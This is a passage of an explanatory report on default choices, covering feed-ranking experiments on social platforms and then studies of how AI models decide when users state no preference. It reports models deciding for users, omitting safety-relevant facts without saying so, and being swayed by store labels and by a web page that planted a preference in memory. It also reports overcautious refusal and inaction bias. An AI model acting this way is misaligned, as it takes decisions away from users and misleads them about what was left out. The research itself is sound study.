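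The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed. This is the same finding as the 69% increase above, with the chronological feed as the baseline. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by around 24% in the period after the election. They conclude that the temporary changes may account for a considerable part of the reported difference.

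A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes widened the gap between the feeds. Suppose untrustworthy content made up 10% of the chronological feed and 5.9% of the ranked feed, and the changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% from 3 November, for 51 of the study's 91 days. Without them, the ranked feed's share would have averaged about 6.8%, which is 32% lower than the chronological feed's instead of 41% lower. If the changes had applied throughout the study, the ranked feed's share without them would have been 22% lower. Under both assumptions, the ordinary ranking would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed.

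The calculation is crude because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted any post by a user with two or more reports, while Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organization's ratings of news sources. The public also doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

*Science*, which had published the study, ran an editorial about the problem. A Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* quotes the editor in chief as saying that no correction was warranted, but that people citing the paper should know about the concerns. Meta replied that it had told the researchers about the changes at the time and stood by Clegg's statements. Graham reports that the researchers, in their reply, acknowledged that a different ranking might have given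 different results but maintained that their findings held. Meta reversed the changes in March 2021.

The dispute also matters for the findings on attitudes. If the ranked feed was unusually mild in those weeks, finding no difference between it and the chronological feed is weaker evidence about the ranking people had before and afterwards.

### Switching the ranking on and off at X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching in either direction between X's ranked "For you" feed and its chronological "Following" feed. In 2023, X let users choose between the two, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had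 been using the ranked feed, X's default, before the experiment, and 24% the chronological one.

The table shows the effect of each switch, in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
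| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the ranked feed on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. A small sample doesn't explain this difference, because 3,759 people started on the ranked feed and could be switched off it, while only 1,206 started on the chronological one. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the figure for policy priorities would have been about −4.7 points, but it was +0.9, with a margin of error of roughly two points.

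Like the Facebook study, this one found no effect on affective polarization. It also found none on party allegiance, whichever feed people switched to. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. The views that changed on X, mainly among Republicans and independents, were about policy priorities and current events, which are probably easier to change in seven weeks.

### Follow lists carry the ranking's history

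Gauthier and colleagues think the effects differ partly because of whom people follow. X's ranking showed people more posts from conservatives and political activists and fewer from news organizations. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the ranking followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who weren't switched. People who were switched from the ranking to the chronological feed kept the accounts they already followed, including any they had found through the ranking.

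The researchers also checked what people who had tried the ranking would see in a chronological feed. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed with newest first. There had been no such difference before the experiment. The estimate comes from a small group who installed a browser extension, and the true difference could plausibly be from about 3 to 15 points.

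An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the baseline. Suppose a man follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, and 15 of them are conservative. He uses the ranked feed for seven weeks and follows 12 more conservative accounts that post at the same rate. His chronological feed now has 112 posts a day, of which 27, or 24%, are conservative. If 26% of his ranked feed is conservative, an auditor who compares his two current feeds will find that the ranking adds 2 percentage points, but it adds 11 compared with the chronological feed he had at the start.

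Once someone has used a ranked feed, turning the ranking off doesn't give them the feed they would have had without it, so a chronological feed is a poor stand-in for their natural shift. Lum and Lazovich's simulation produced this problem with artificial users, and the experiment on X provides evidence of it among real ones.

This mechanism probably doesn't explain everything. When people switched the ranking off, they saw fewer posts from liberal activists and more from both liberal and conservative news outlets, yet their views stayed about the same. The researchers also didn't randomize which feed people had been using before the study. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the contrast between switching the ranking on and switching it off, but these people may also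 differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they want to control what they see.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that follow lists also explain the Facebook result, but nobody has run the reverse experiment there by giving the ranking to people who had been without it. They note that experiments in which people left Facebook have found some political effects. Leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the ranking, so those results fit the explanation but don't prove it.

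### Three feeds on Bluesky

On Bluesky, a smaller platform similar to X, newest first is the default, and outside developers can build other feeds. Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, used this to run an eight-week experiment with Bluesky users around the 2024 US election. They assigned each user to the chronological feed or to one of two rankings:

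- **Engagement-based.** Posts come first if they resemble what the user has engaged with before or what is popular with other users.
- **Diversified extremity.** This starts from the engagement-based ranking but changes the order of political posts. It lowers posts from "superposters", who post more than five times in 24 hours, then lowers toxic posts and raises constructive ones.

The engagement-based feed contained much more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one. *Detox for social media*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, puts the increase at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users of the engagement-based feed also became worse at judging what was normal on the platform. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that people had a positive experience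 with both other feeds.

The effects on users were more mixed. According to a referee's summary in the peer-review file for *Redesigning algorithms*, people with the chronological feed felt less hostility toward the other party and perceived less hostility between the parties. The experiment found no effect on how users engaged with posts. The result on hostility differs from those on Facebook and X, but it came from an exploratory analysis, and Bluesky's users lean strongly left.

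The researchers built the engagement-based ranking themselves, so no company could change it during the study, but it may not behave like the ranking on any large platform. One referee asked whether it was supposed to imitate existing rankings or to maximize engagement.

### The dispute over "representative"

*Nature* sent the plan for this experiment to referees before it began. At that stage, the researchers called their third feed "representative diversification". At least 25% of its partisan content would have come from the side opposite the user's, and it would have ranked toxic posts and posts from very frequent posters lower.

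Two referees objected to the word "representative". The first thought the feed "might be better characterized as the feed intended to be depolarizing", and added that a truly representative feed might be the most polarizing of the three. The second said that if the aim was to show people representative posts, the researchers could simply pick posts at random from both sides.

In the peer-review file, Brady and colleagues reply that the word has two meanings. A feed can represent everything people post, so that frequent posters dominate it, or it can represent the platform's users, with each person counting about equally. They wanted the second because frequent posters tend to have more extreme views. They dropped the 75/25 split but kept the name.

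The second referee was still not satisfied. In a pilot, 2.8% of posts in the revised feed were toxic, close to the platform's overall rate of 2.9% and below the engagement-based feed's 4.3%. But a feed can match the platform on toxicity and still differ from it on topic, extremity or the balance between left and right. By the referee's reading of the pilot, the revised feed had about 39% more constructive posts than the platform as a whole. The researchers then renamed the feed "diversified extremity".

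The new name is more accurate because it describes what the designers changed. The old one made a set of preferences, for calmer and more constructive political posts, sound like a neutral sample. Those preferences may be good, and many users might share them, but the designers still need to justify them, and calling the feed "representative" doesn't do that. The feed was also designed to show people more constructive posts than the engagement-based one, but according to the second referee's report on the results, it showed fewer.

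### Changing the platforms' own rankings

The longest of the four experiments did not test a chronological feed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, compared the ordinary rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with five alternatives that they hoped would reduce hostility. Their 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that changed their feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. Two alternatives reordered posts. One moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and the other also moved down posts with insults and outrage. Two more replaced political posts, one with posts that defy stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts likely to interest both sides. The fifth added news from 95 sources.

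Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 0-to-100 scale of how warmly people feel toward each party, the gap between their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's average growth in the US of 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth. The gap shrank partly because people felt cooler toward their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

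The alternatives also made people's reported experiences on the platforms slightly worse, mainly when they added news or posts that defied stereotypes. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

The polarization result is statistically significant, but not by a wide margin, and polarization was one of ten outcomes the researchers planned to test. If the ten tests were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 40%. An earlier experiment makes the result more believable. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a similar extension to rerank hostile and antidemocratic posts for 1,256 users of X over ten days, and Stray and colleagues put the resulting change in the gap at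 2.1 points.

### What each comparison can answer

The comparison feed in these experiments was sometimes ranked by the platform and sometimes sorted newest first. Researchers often call a comparison feed the "control", which can make it sound like the absence of treatment.

| Experiment | Comparison feed | Effect it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Meta's rankings, with Facebook's changing during the study | Taking the ranking away from people used to it |
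| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking switched on | Newest first | Giving X's ranking to people who had avoided it |
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking switched off | X's ranking | Taking it away from people used to it |
| Brady and colleagues | Newest first, Bluesky's default | Giving people a ranking that researchers built |
| Stray and colleagues | Each platform's ranking | Making that ranking less hostile |

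Suppose a survey scores hostility at 50 among people with a chronological feed, 54 among people with the platform's ranking and 52 among people with a redesigned ranking. The redesign reduces hostility by 2 points if the control is the platform's ranking, but increases it by 2 points if the control is the chronological feed. A company deciding whether to improve its current product needs the first comparison, while a legislator deciding whether to require a chronological feed by default needs to compare it with both rankings.

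The Prosocial Ranking Challenge therefore can't show whether its alternatives are better than a chronological feed. But it shows that platforms have more than two options and that, at least on X, a feed can be less divisive without reducing the time people spend there.

### Compliance and drop-out

Participants don't always use the feed that researchers give them. In the experiment on X, 85% said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed, and the rate was 89% among those whose browsers the researchers could check. Using the wrong feed would make the two groups more alike, so the reported effects are probably a little too small. Stray and colleagues' extension changed feeds automatically, but only on desktop computers. Most people use social media mainly on their phones, where participants still saw the ordinary rankings.

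People who drop out can distort the results more seriously. On Bluesky, the researchers excluded anyone who logged in too rarely or answered too few surveys, and the chronological group lost slightly more people than the others. If the people who left were those who found the chronological feed dull, the remaining users would make it look more enjoyable than it is. The second referee thought the difference was too small to explain the results but asked for further checks. On X, 22.7% of people who had to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who didn't. The researchers found that their main results held under pessimistic assumptions about who had left.

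The Prosocial Ranking Challenge lost many more participants. Its first survey drew 16,823 responses and its last drew 3,739. The researchers found no significant difference between those who left and those who stayed, but people who keep an extension installed for months may be unusual in ways that a survey doesn't capture.

### When only some users switch

In all four experiments, the participants were a tiny fraction of the platform's users. Everyone else kept posting, sharing and competing for attention as before. This limits what a legislator who wants to change the default for everybody can learn from the results.

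Let *Y*(*f*, *s*) be the average outcome for people who have feed *f* when a share *s* of all users has a chronological feed. An experiment with few participants measures *Y*(newest first, 0) − *Y*(ranked, 0). Moving everyone to newest first would have a different effect:

*Y*(newest first, 1) − *Y*(ranked, 0) = [*Y*(newest first, 0) − *Y*(ranked, 0)] + [*Y*(newest first, 1) − *Y*(newest first, 0)]

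The experiment measures only how switching to a chronological feed affects a user while other people keep their existing feeds, not how that user would be further affected if everyone else switched too.

An experiment that switches only a few people to a chronological feed can understate or overstate the effect of switching everyone. Suppose 20% of the posts in a ranked feed are angry, but only 15% in the feeds of the few people who switch, a drop of 5 percentage points. If everyone switched, angry posts might lose the large audiences that the ranking gave them, so that fewer people passed them on and the share fell to 8%, a drop of 12 points. But accounts might instead post more often to stay near the top, as Dean Eckles expected politicians' staff to do, and the share might be 17%, a drop of only 3 points.

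Stray and colleagues expect that applying their rankings to everyone would reduce polarization further, because less polarized people tend to share less polarizing posts and because writers would adapt to what the ranking rewards. That is plausible for rankings that favor constructive posts, but a chronological feed rewards frequent posting, so the argument doesn't apply there. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized trials rest on assumptions that social media can easily violate, especially for effects on a whole society. It recommends combining them with observational evidence, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do.

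The seven-week experiment on X may also have been too short to show the full effect. Stray and colleagues, citing industry experience, say that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. Even six months is short compared with the years that many participants had already spent with a ranked feed. A better test would randomly assign new users to a ranked or chronological feed on the day they join and follow them for years. Twitter's holdout group came closer to this than any of the four experiments, but Huszár and colleagues studied what its members saw, not what they came to believe.

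## What AI models choose when the user has not said

Feeds and pension plans follow written rules. Some developers publish general guidance for their language models, but it doesn't cover which toothpaste to buy for a user who names no brand or budget. The model still picks one, and if it tends to pick the same one, that choice becomes the default for everyone who asks a similar question. No settings page lists this default, so researchers have to find it by experiment.

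### Rankings that leave the question open

Suppose the traveler going to Paris tells her assistant that she ranks four extras in this order: a window seat, a hot meal, wifi, and access to the station lounge. Two tickets cost the same. One comes with the window seat and the lounge, the other with the meal and wifi. The assistant can't tell from her ranking which ticket she would prefer. If the extras are worth 10, 9, 8 and 1 points to her, the second ticket is better by 17 to 11. If they are worth 10, 4, 3 and 1, which also fits her ranking, the first is better by 11 to 7.

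*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on questions like this and on matching questions that the stated preferences did settle. When the preferences did not settle a question, the only correct response was that the answer could not be determined. All four models did much worse on these questions, with accuracy near zero in several settings.

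When comparing bundles, all four models nearly always used the lexicographic rule, which compares the best item in each bundle and moves to the next best only if there is a tie. The first ticket wins under this rule because it has the window seat. The models kept to the rule even when one bundle held a single item and the other held 20. For the traveler, this would mean choosing a window seat alone over a ticket with all the other extras.

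Some people do choose this way, but the ranking doesn't show that she does. Few responses flagged the rule as an assumption. An answer that named its assumption still counted as wrong, but the gap stayed about the same when Hosseini and colleagues counted such answers as right.

They found a different pattern when the list of comparisons was incomplete. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C, but this doesn't settle how she ranks A and D. Claude and Gemini often failed to recognize such unsettled pairs. They used makeshift rules, such as counting how many comparisons an item had won, or rejected the list as faulty. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on unsettled pairs, but partly because they stopped searching too early, and they also called pairs incomparable when the list did settle them. A model can therefore appear appropriately cautious because it hasn't read the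 user's preferences carefully.

Models recognized unsettled questions more often when "there is not enough information to decide" was one of the options, though the gain depended on the task. With the incomplete lists, the option helped Gemini but led Claude to choose it even when the answer was determined. When models could write code, they no longer made the errors caused by long lists, but they always answered unsettled bundle questions incorrectly because they wrote the assumption into the program.

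### When an assistant remembers that someone likes short answers

Many assistants now save notes about their users and apply them to later questions. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested the effect of such notes using 100 everyday decisions. In 20 of them, the right answer depends on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. The five models were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only the saved notes differed between conditions.

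Two AI judges graded each answer. An answer counted as deciding for the user if both agreed that it picked an option without laying out the trade-off. When memory held only relevant facts about the user, 0 to 3% of answers did this. Adding the note "Prefers short, simple answers" gave these results:

| Model | Answers that decided for the user |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% |
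| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 10% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% |

Each figure comes from 40 answers, so Luna's 3% is one answer. When a web page planted a similar preference in memory, three of the models decided for the user far more often than with neutral memory, and the other two were unaffected.

In one scenario, a parent of two young children asks whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh. Gemini, with the note about short answers in memory, recommended the train because of the carbon footprint and because it is usually easier with small children. That may be good advice, but it gives weight to emissions when the parent may not, and it leaves out the reasons to fly. The note was about length, but Gemini acted as if it also allowed the model to choose for the parent.

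The same note made all five models more likely to leave out information that could change the decision or protect the user. The share of answers with such an omission rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini and from 4% to 12% for Luna. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. A short answer can still include this information. Gemini took 23 words to answer a question about where to set up a generator, and it kept the warning about how far the generator should be from the house.

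Cahyono's benchmark treats laying out the trade-off as the proper response to a value-dependent question, which requires deciding which considerations to include. One AI model drafted them, another checked them, and Cahyono was the only human reviewer. Comparing an answer with this list can show that it omitted the case for flying, but not that the list itself favors neither side.

### Shopping for a "typical person"

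An AI assistant told to buy something has to pick a product even if the request is vague. To study how agents choose in this situation, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store that showed eight products in two rows of four. They told each agent that the user had no particular requirements and asked it to choose "what would work well for a typical person". They shuffled the positions, changed prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels at random, so they could measure the effect of each change separately.

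They estimated a score *U* for each product and assumed that the agent picks product *j* with probability

*P*(*j*) = *e*^*U_j* / sum of *e*^*U_k* over all eight products

Anything that adds *b* to a product's score multiplies its odds of being chosen by *e*^*b*. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label from the store added 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. This raises a 10% chance of being chosen to 24%. The table applies the same calculation to other changes.

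| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price lower by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

For all three models, moving up a row helped a product more than a 10% price cut. GPT-4.1 also chose more often from the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 from the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from the last two. With eight identical products, each would have a 12.5% chance of being chosen if position made no difference. Claude's estimated chance of choosing the one in the bottom right corner was 4.5%, compared with about five times that for one in the best places on the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference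 for Claude or GPT-4.1 and only reduced the effect for Gemini. Position still mattered when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page.

These effects let the store and its sellers influence the default. The store controls the order of products and the "Overall Pick" label, and sellers control the descriptions. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, the product's market share rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a mousepad's share by 22 points.

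Agents also made mistakes when one choice was plainly better. In one test, the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, and GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time.

### Different models, different favorites

Which product gets chosen also depends on the model. In the mock store, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. People who shop for themselves have varied tastes, so a few will buy even an unpopular stapler. If many of them let one model choose, they will get the products it tends to pick instead of the ones they would have picked.

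A model update can change these favorites without any action by the user. While Allouah and colleagues were writing, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The products stayed the same, but one Fitbit watch's share of selections fell by 25 percentage points, and the most often chosen desk lamp and toilet paper changed. The model also went from slightly favoring the bottom row to favoring the top.

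A later poster from the same project, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It reports the same general pattern, including position effects that differ between models, a penalty for sponsored products and a large boost for products the store endorses.

Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) compares newer models' recommendations in 161 categories, mostly software and business services. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra had different favorites in 33 of the 121 categories that could be compared. When asked in six different phrasings for a service that runs untrusted code safely, Sol chose Modal every time and Astra chose E2B every time. Some of the other differences are weakly supported, because each model answered each phrasing only once and a favorite could be a product chosen in just two or three of the six answers.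 The questions also described the buyer's needs in some detail, so they left less for the model to decide than a request like "buy a good stapler".

In other categories the models agreed completely. All seven systems that Latent Space tested recommended the company Ramp for managing corporate spending in all 42 answers. A user who distrusts one model's default would get the same recommendation from the others.

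### Agents compared with people

A bias in an agent matters less if people have the same bias when they shop for themselves. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models and 30 people choose between pairs of similar products. Ten were OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The others were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, two Llama 4 models and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers varied which product came first and added sales messages such as "This product is a best seller!" to some pages.

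The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Sales message | Viewed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +62 | +25 | +13 | +17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +49 | +34 | +31 | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +47 | +33 | +37 | −9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +3 | −1 | +1 | +89 |
| People | +5 | +9 | +10 | +4 |

GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, chose whichever product came first. The larger models seem to have compared features in order. When the two products had equal ratings, the effect of a lower price on GPT-5's choices rose from 25 points to 76. When the prices were equal too, the effect of a sales message rose from 13 points to 53. This resembles the lexicographic rule for bundles, in which the next item matters only if there is a tie, although the experiment doesn't show how the models reached their choices.

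The comparison with people is rough. Among the 30 participants, only the effect of sales messages was statistically significant. Differences between people can also cancel out in an average. If half of a group prefers the cheaper product and half assumes that a higher price means better quality, the average effect of price is zero even though everyone responds to it. A model that applies the same rule every time will show a large effect.

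Agents may also be less biased than people at an earlier stage, when they decide which products to look at. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 sessions by agents using five models with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people, and a low rank did less to reduce a product's chance of being inspected. But unlike people, the agents were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list.

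Users can override much of this by stating a preference. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position and added that the user was price sensitive, a 10% price cut raised a product's odds by 81% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 165% for GPT-4.1, compared with less than 20% before. The "Overall Pick" label no longer clearly affected either model. In the experiment with pairs, a note that the user distrusted expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of sales messages. But Cherep and colleagues also found that a single stated preference tended to crowd out everything else. A user who mentions a tight budget may get the cheapest product with little regard for its ratings, even if she cares about those too.

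### Leaning toward "no"

In several studies, models defaulted to doing nothing when the question was whether to act at all. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' answers to moral dilemmas with people's. In dilemmas that set the greater good against a moral rule, such as whether to break the rule to prevent a larger harm, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. This is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from inaction more leniently than equal harm from action.

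Most of the models also tended to answer "no", regardless of which action that meant. Suppose a woman knows that a colleague is cheating on his expenses. If she asks "Should I report him?", a model with this bias answers no, which means staying silent. If she asks "Should I stay silent?", it also answers no, which means reporting him. Omission bias alone would favor silence both times. According to the preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, people did not have this bias toward "no", and GPT-4o was the only model without it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models still showed both biases in more natural dilemmas, where people showed neither.

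Cheung and colleagues think the biases probably come from fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Developers may have rewarded caution to stop chatbots from recommending harmful actions, and the caution may have spread to cases where doing nothing is also harmful.

Those models were mostly from 2024. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, ran a larger test on eight models, though only the two Qwen3.5 models are recent and none is among today's strongest. They wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a deer is badly injured and a friend could end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the question is whether to have him kill the deer. In the second, he will kill it unless someone stops him, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the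 deer alive in the first version and dead in the second.

| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

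The first column shows the same pattern as the employees who stayed in a pension plan when their employer enrolled them and stayed out when it didn't. In those dilemmas, the outcome depends on whoever set events in motion. If one hospital schedules an operation by default and another doesn't, such a model would advise both to leave things as they are.

Within each model family, the larger model had less omission bias, which suggests that today's strongest models may have less still, though they would need to be tested. The levels in the table are also higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues chose 218 dilemmas that AI personas representing different moral theories disagreed about. The average rate of double "no" answers was 30% in this set, compared with 17% in a random sample from the full set of 657. Inaction always corresponds to "no" in this test, so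 the test can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no".

Small changes in wording can affect such tests too. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers shifted when the options' labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that some earlier findings about models' moral views don't hold up. Asking each question in two versions partly guards against this problem by measuring whether the answers are consistent.

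Prompting models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias, but sometimes also made them more likely to answer "yes" both times. A developer who wants to correct the bias therefore has to decide how much of each error to accept. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* likewise argues that choosing which cognitive biases a model should keep is an ethical decision, since some of them are useful.

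### Picking, asking, listing or refusing

When a user has not stated a preference that the task depends on, a model can pick an option, ask the user, list the trade-offs or refuse, and each of these has a different drawback for the user.

| Response | What it costs the user | When the cost is low |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | A poor choice, perhaps based on an assumption she never sees | The options are similar, or she can easily undo the choice |
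| Ask | An interruption, and a delay if she is away | She is available and her answer would change the choice |
| List the trade-offs | Time to read them and make up her mind | The decision is important and can wait |
| Refuse | She gets no help, and whatever was already going to happen happens | Someone better placed can help, and there is no deadline |

A simple model shows when asking is better than picking. If the assistant's best guess is right with probability *p*, a wrong guess costs the user *L* and a question costs her *q*, then it should ask when

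(1 − *p*) × *L* > *q*

Suppose the assistant thinks the traveler wants the 10:00 train, a mistake would cost her the equivalent of €40, and answering a question would take €3 worth of her time. If the assistant is 70% confident, the expected cost of guessing is €12, so it should ask. If it is 95% confident, the expected cost is €2, so it should book the train. A high enough risk from waiting can make booking the better choice even at 70% confidence, for example if the cheap seats may sell out before she replies.

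The formula's weak point is *p*. A model that applies the lexicographic rule without noticing that it has made an assumption will treat its guess as certain, so the formula will never lead it to ask. Hosseini and colleagues found that telling models not to make assumptions didn't reliably fix the problem.

Experiments on shopping agents are weak evidence of how often agents would choose to ask the user a question. Cherep and colleagues gave their agents nine actions, such as clicking and scrolling, but asking the user was not among them. Allouah and colleagues told theirs to select a product and state any assumptions about the user's needs. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), the agent could ask for clarification or stop, but its instructions described a user who wanted the purchase completed and didn't want interruptions unless they were truly necessary. Developers can make an agent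 ask more or less often by changing an instruction like that.

That paper also describes a way to make the decision to ask depend less on the agent's confidence. A second, cheaper model receives the shopper's stated concern and the product information, but not the instruction to complete the purchase. If it judges that the information doesn't justify buying, the software limits the agent to asking the shopper for confirmation. She still has to answer, but she doesn't have to undo a purchase.

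Listing the trade-offs leaves more of the decision to the user, but reading them takes time. In Cahyono's benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers had a median length of 482 words, or about two minutes' reading, before a planted preference shortened them. Someone planning a trip with 20 small decisions would not want 20 such answers. The order of a list can also steer the user, as it steered the housekeeper deciding on a plea deal.

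Cahyono tested a compromise for users who want brevity. The model first lists one to three points the user must know, without seeing the notes about the user's personality or tastes, and then writes the short answer. This cut the share of answers that made the decision for the user from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek, from 40% to zero for Claude Haiku and from 35% to 5% for Gemini. These figures are for users whose notes described them as anxious and fond of short answers, and who also asked the model to keep it simple.

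In a conversation, refusing to answer is similar to a no-op, and it can be just as harmful when something bad is already happening. A refusal can also be superficial, because the model may still choose if asked again. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally declined to judge a dilemma on the grounds that an AI has no moral preferences. When this happened, the researchers asked the model to choose one of the available options and recorded its choice.

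## What people say they want an AI system to decide

A developer could try to keep a model's own habits out of a decision by having it pick whatever the user would have picked. This seems neutral because the standard comes from the user, but the developer has to predict the user's choice and find out whether the user wanted the system to choose at all. For a new user, the closest substitute for knowing their preferences is what most people say they want.

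### Instructions or past choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people can convey their preferences to an AI agent. They asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs with different prizes and odds. Each person then wrote instructions for an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that would make similar choices for them with real money at stake. Finally, everyone made 13 new choices, and the researchers counted how many of these an agent would have matched.

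| What the agent knew | New choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A description that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

Past choices guided the agent better than instructions for 46% of people and worse for 28%, with the rest tied. Both improved only slightly on what the agent could guess without any information about the person. Out of 13 choices, it matched about 8.5 with no information, 9.2 with instructions and 9.6 with past choices.

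The instructions did worse mainly because people found their preferences hard to put into words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI-written descriptions, and used words like "highest" and "chance" where the AI wrote about expected value. People were also poor at judging which method suited them. When asked which agent should decide for them, only 56% of those for whom the choice mattered picked the more accurate one, which is not clearly better than a coin toss.

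An agent that receives both a user's instructions and her past choices needs a rule for when they conflict. Suppose the traveler going to Paris writes "keep it cheap", which suggests the €35 train at dawn, but her last five bookings were all for the 17:30, which costs €58. In the lottery experiment, when the two sources led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Whether an agent follows a user's instructions or her past choices therefore depends partly on which model it uses.

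Neither source reliably shows what she wants. Her employer may have paid for the evening trains, or a booking site may have listed them first. Pension enrollment has the same problem, because people's choices partly reflect the default they faced. What people say they want can also differ from what they do, as it did for the Twitter users who said they wanted fewer of the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking picked for them.

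### Adviser, coach or delegate

People also have preferences about who makes the decision. For Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three. Each player held colored chips with private values and could propose swaps, such as seven red chips for three green ones. Every game offered a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

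- An **adviser** recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- A **coach** commented on a move the player had already drafted.
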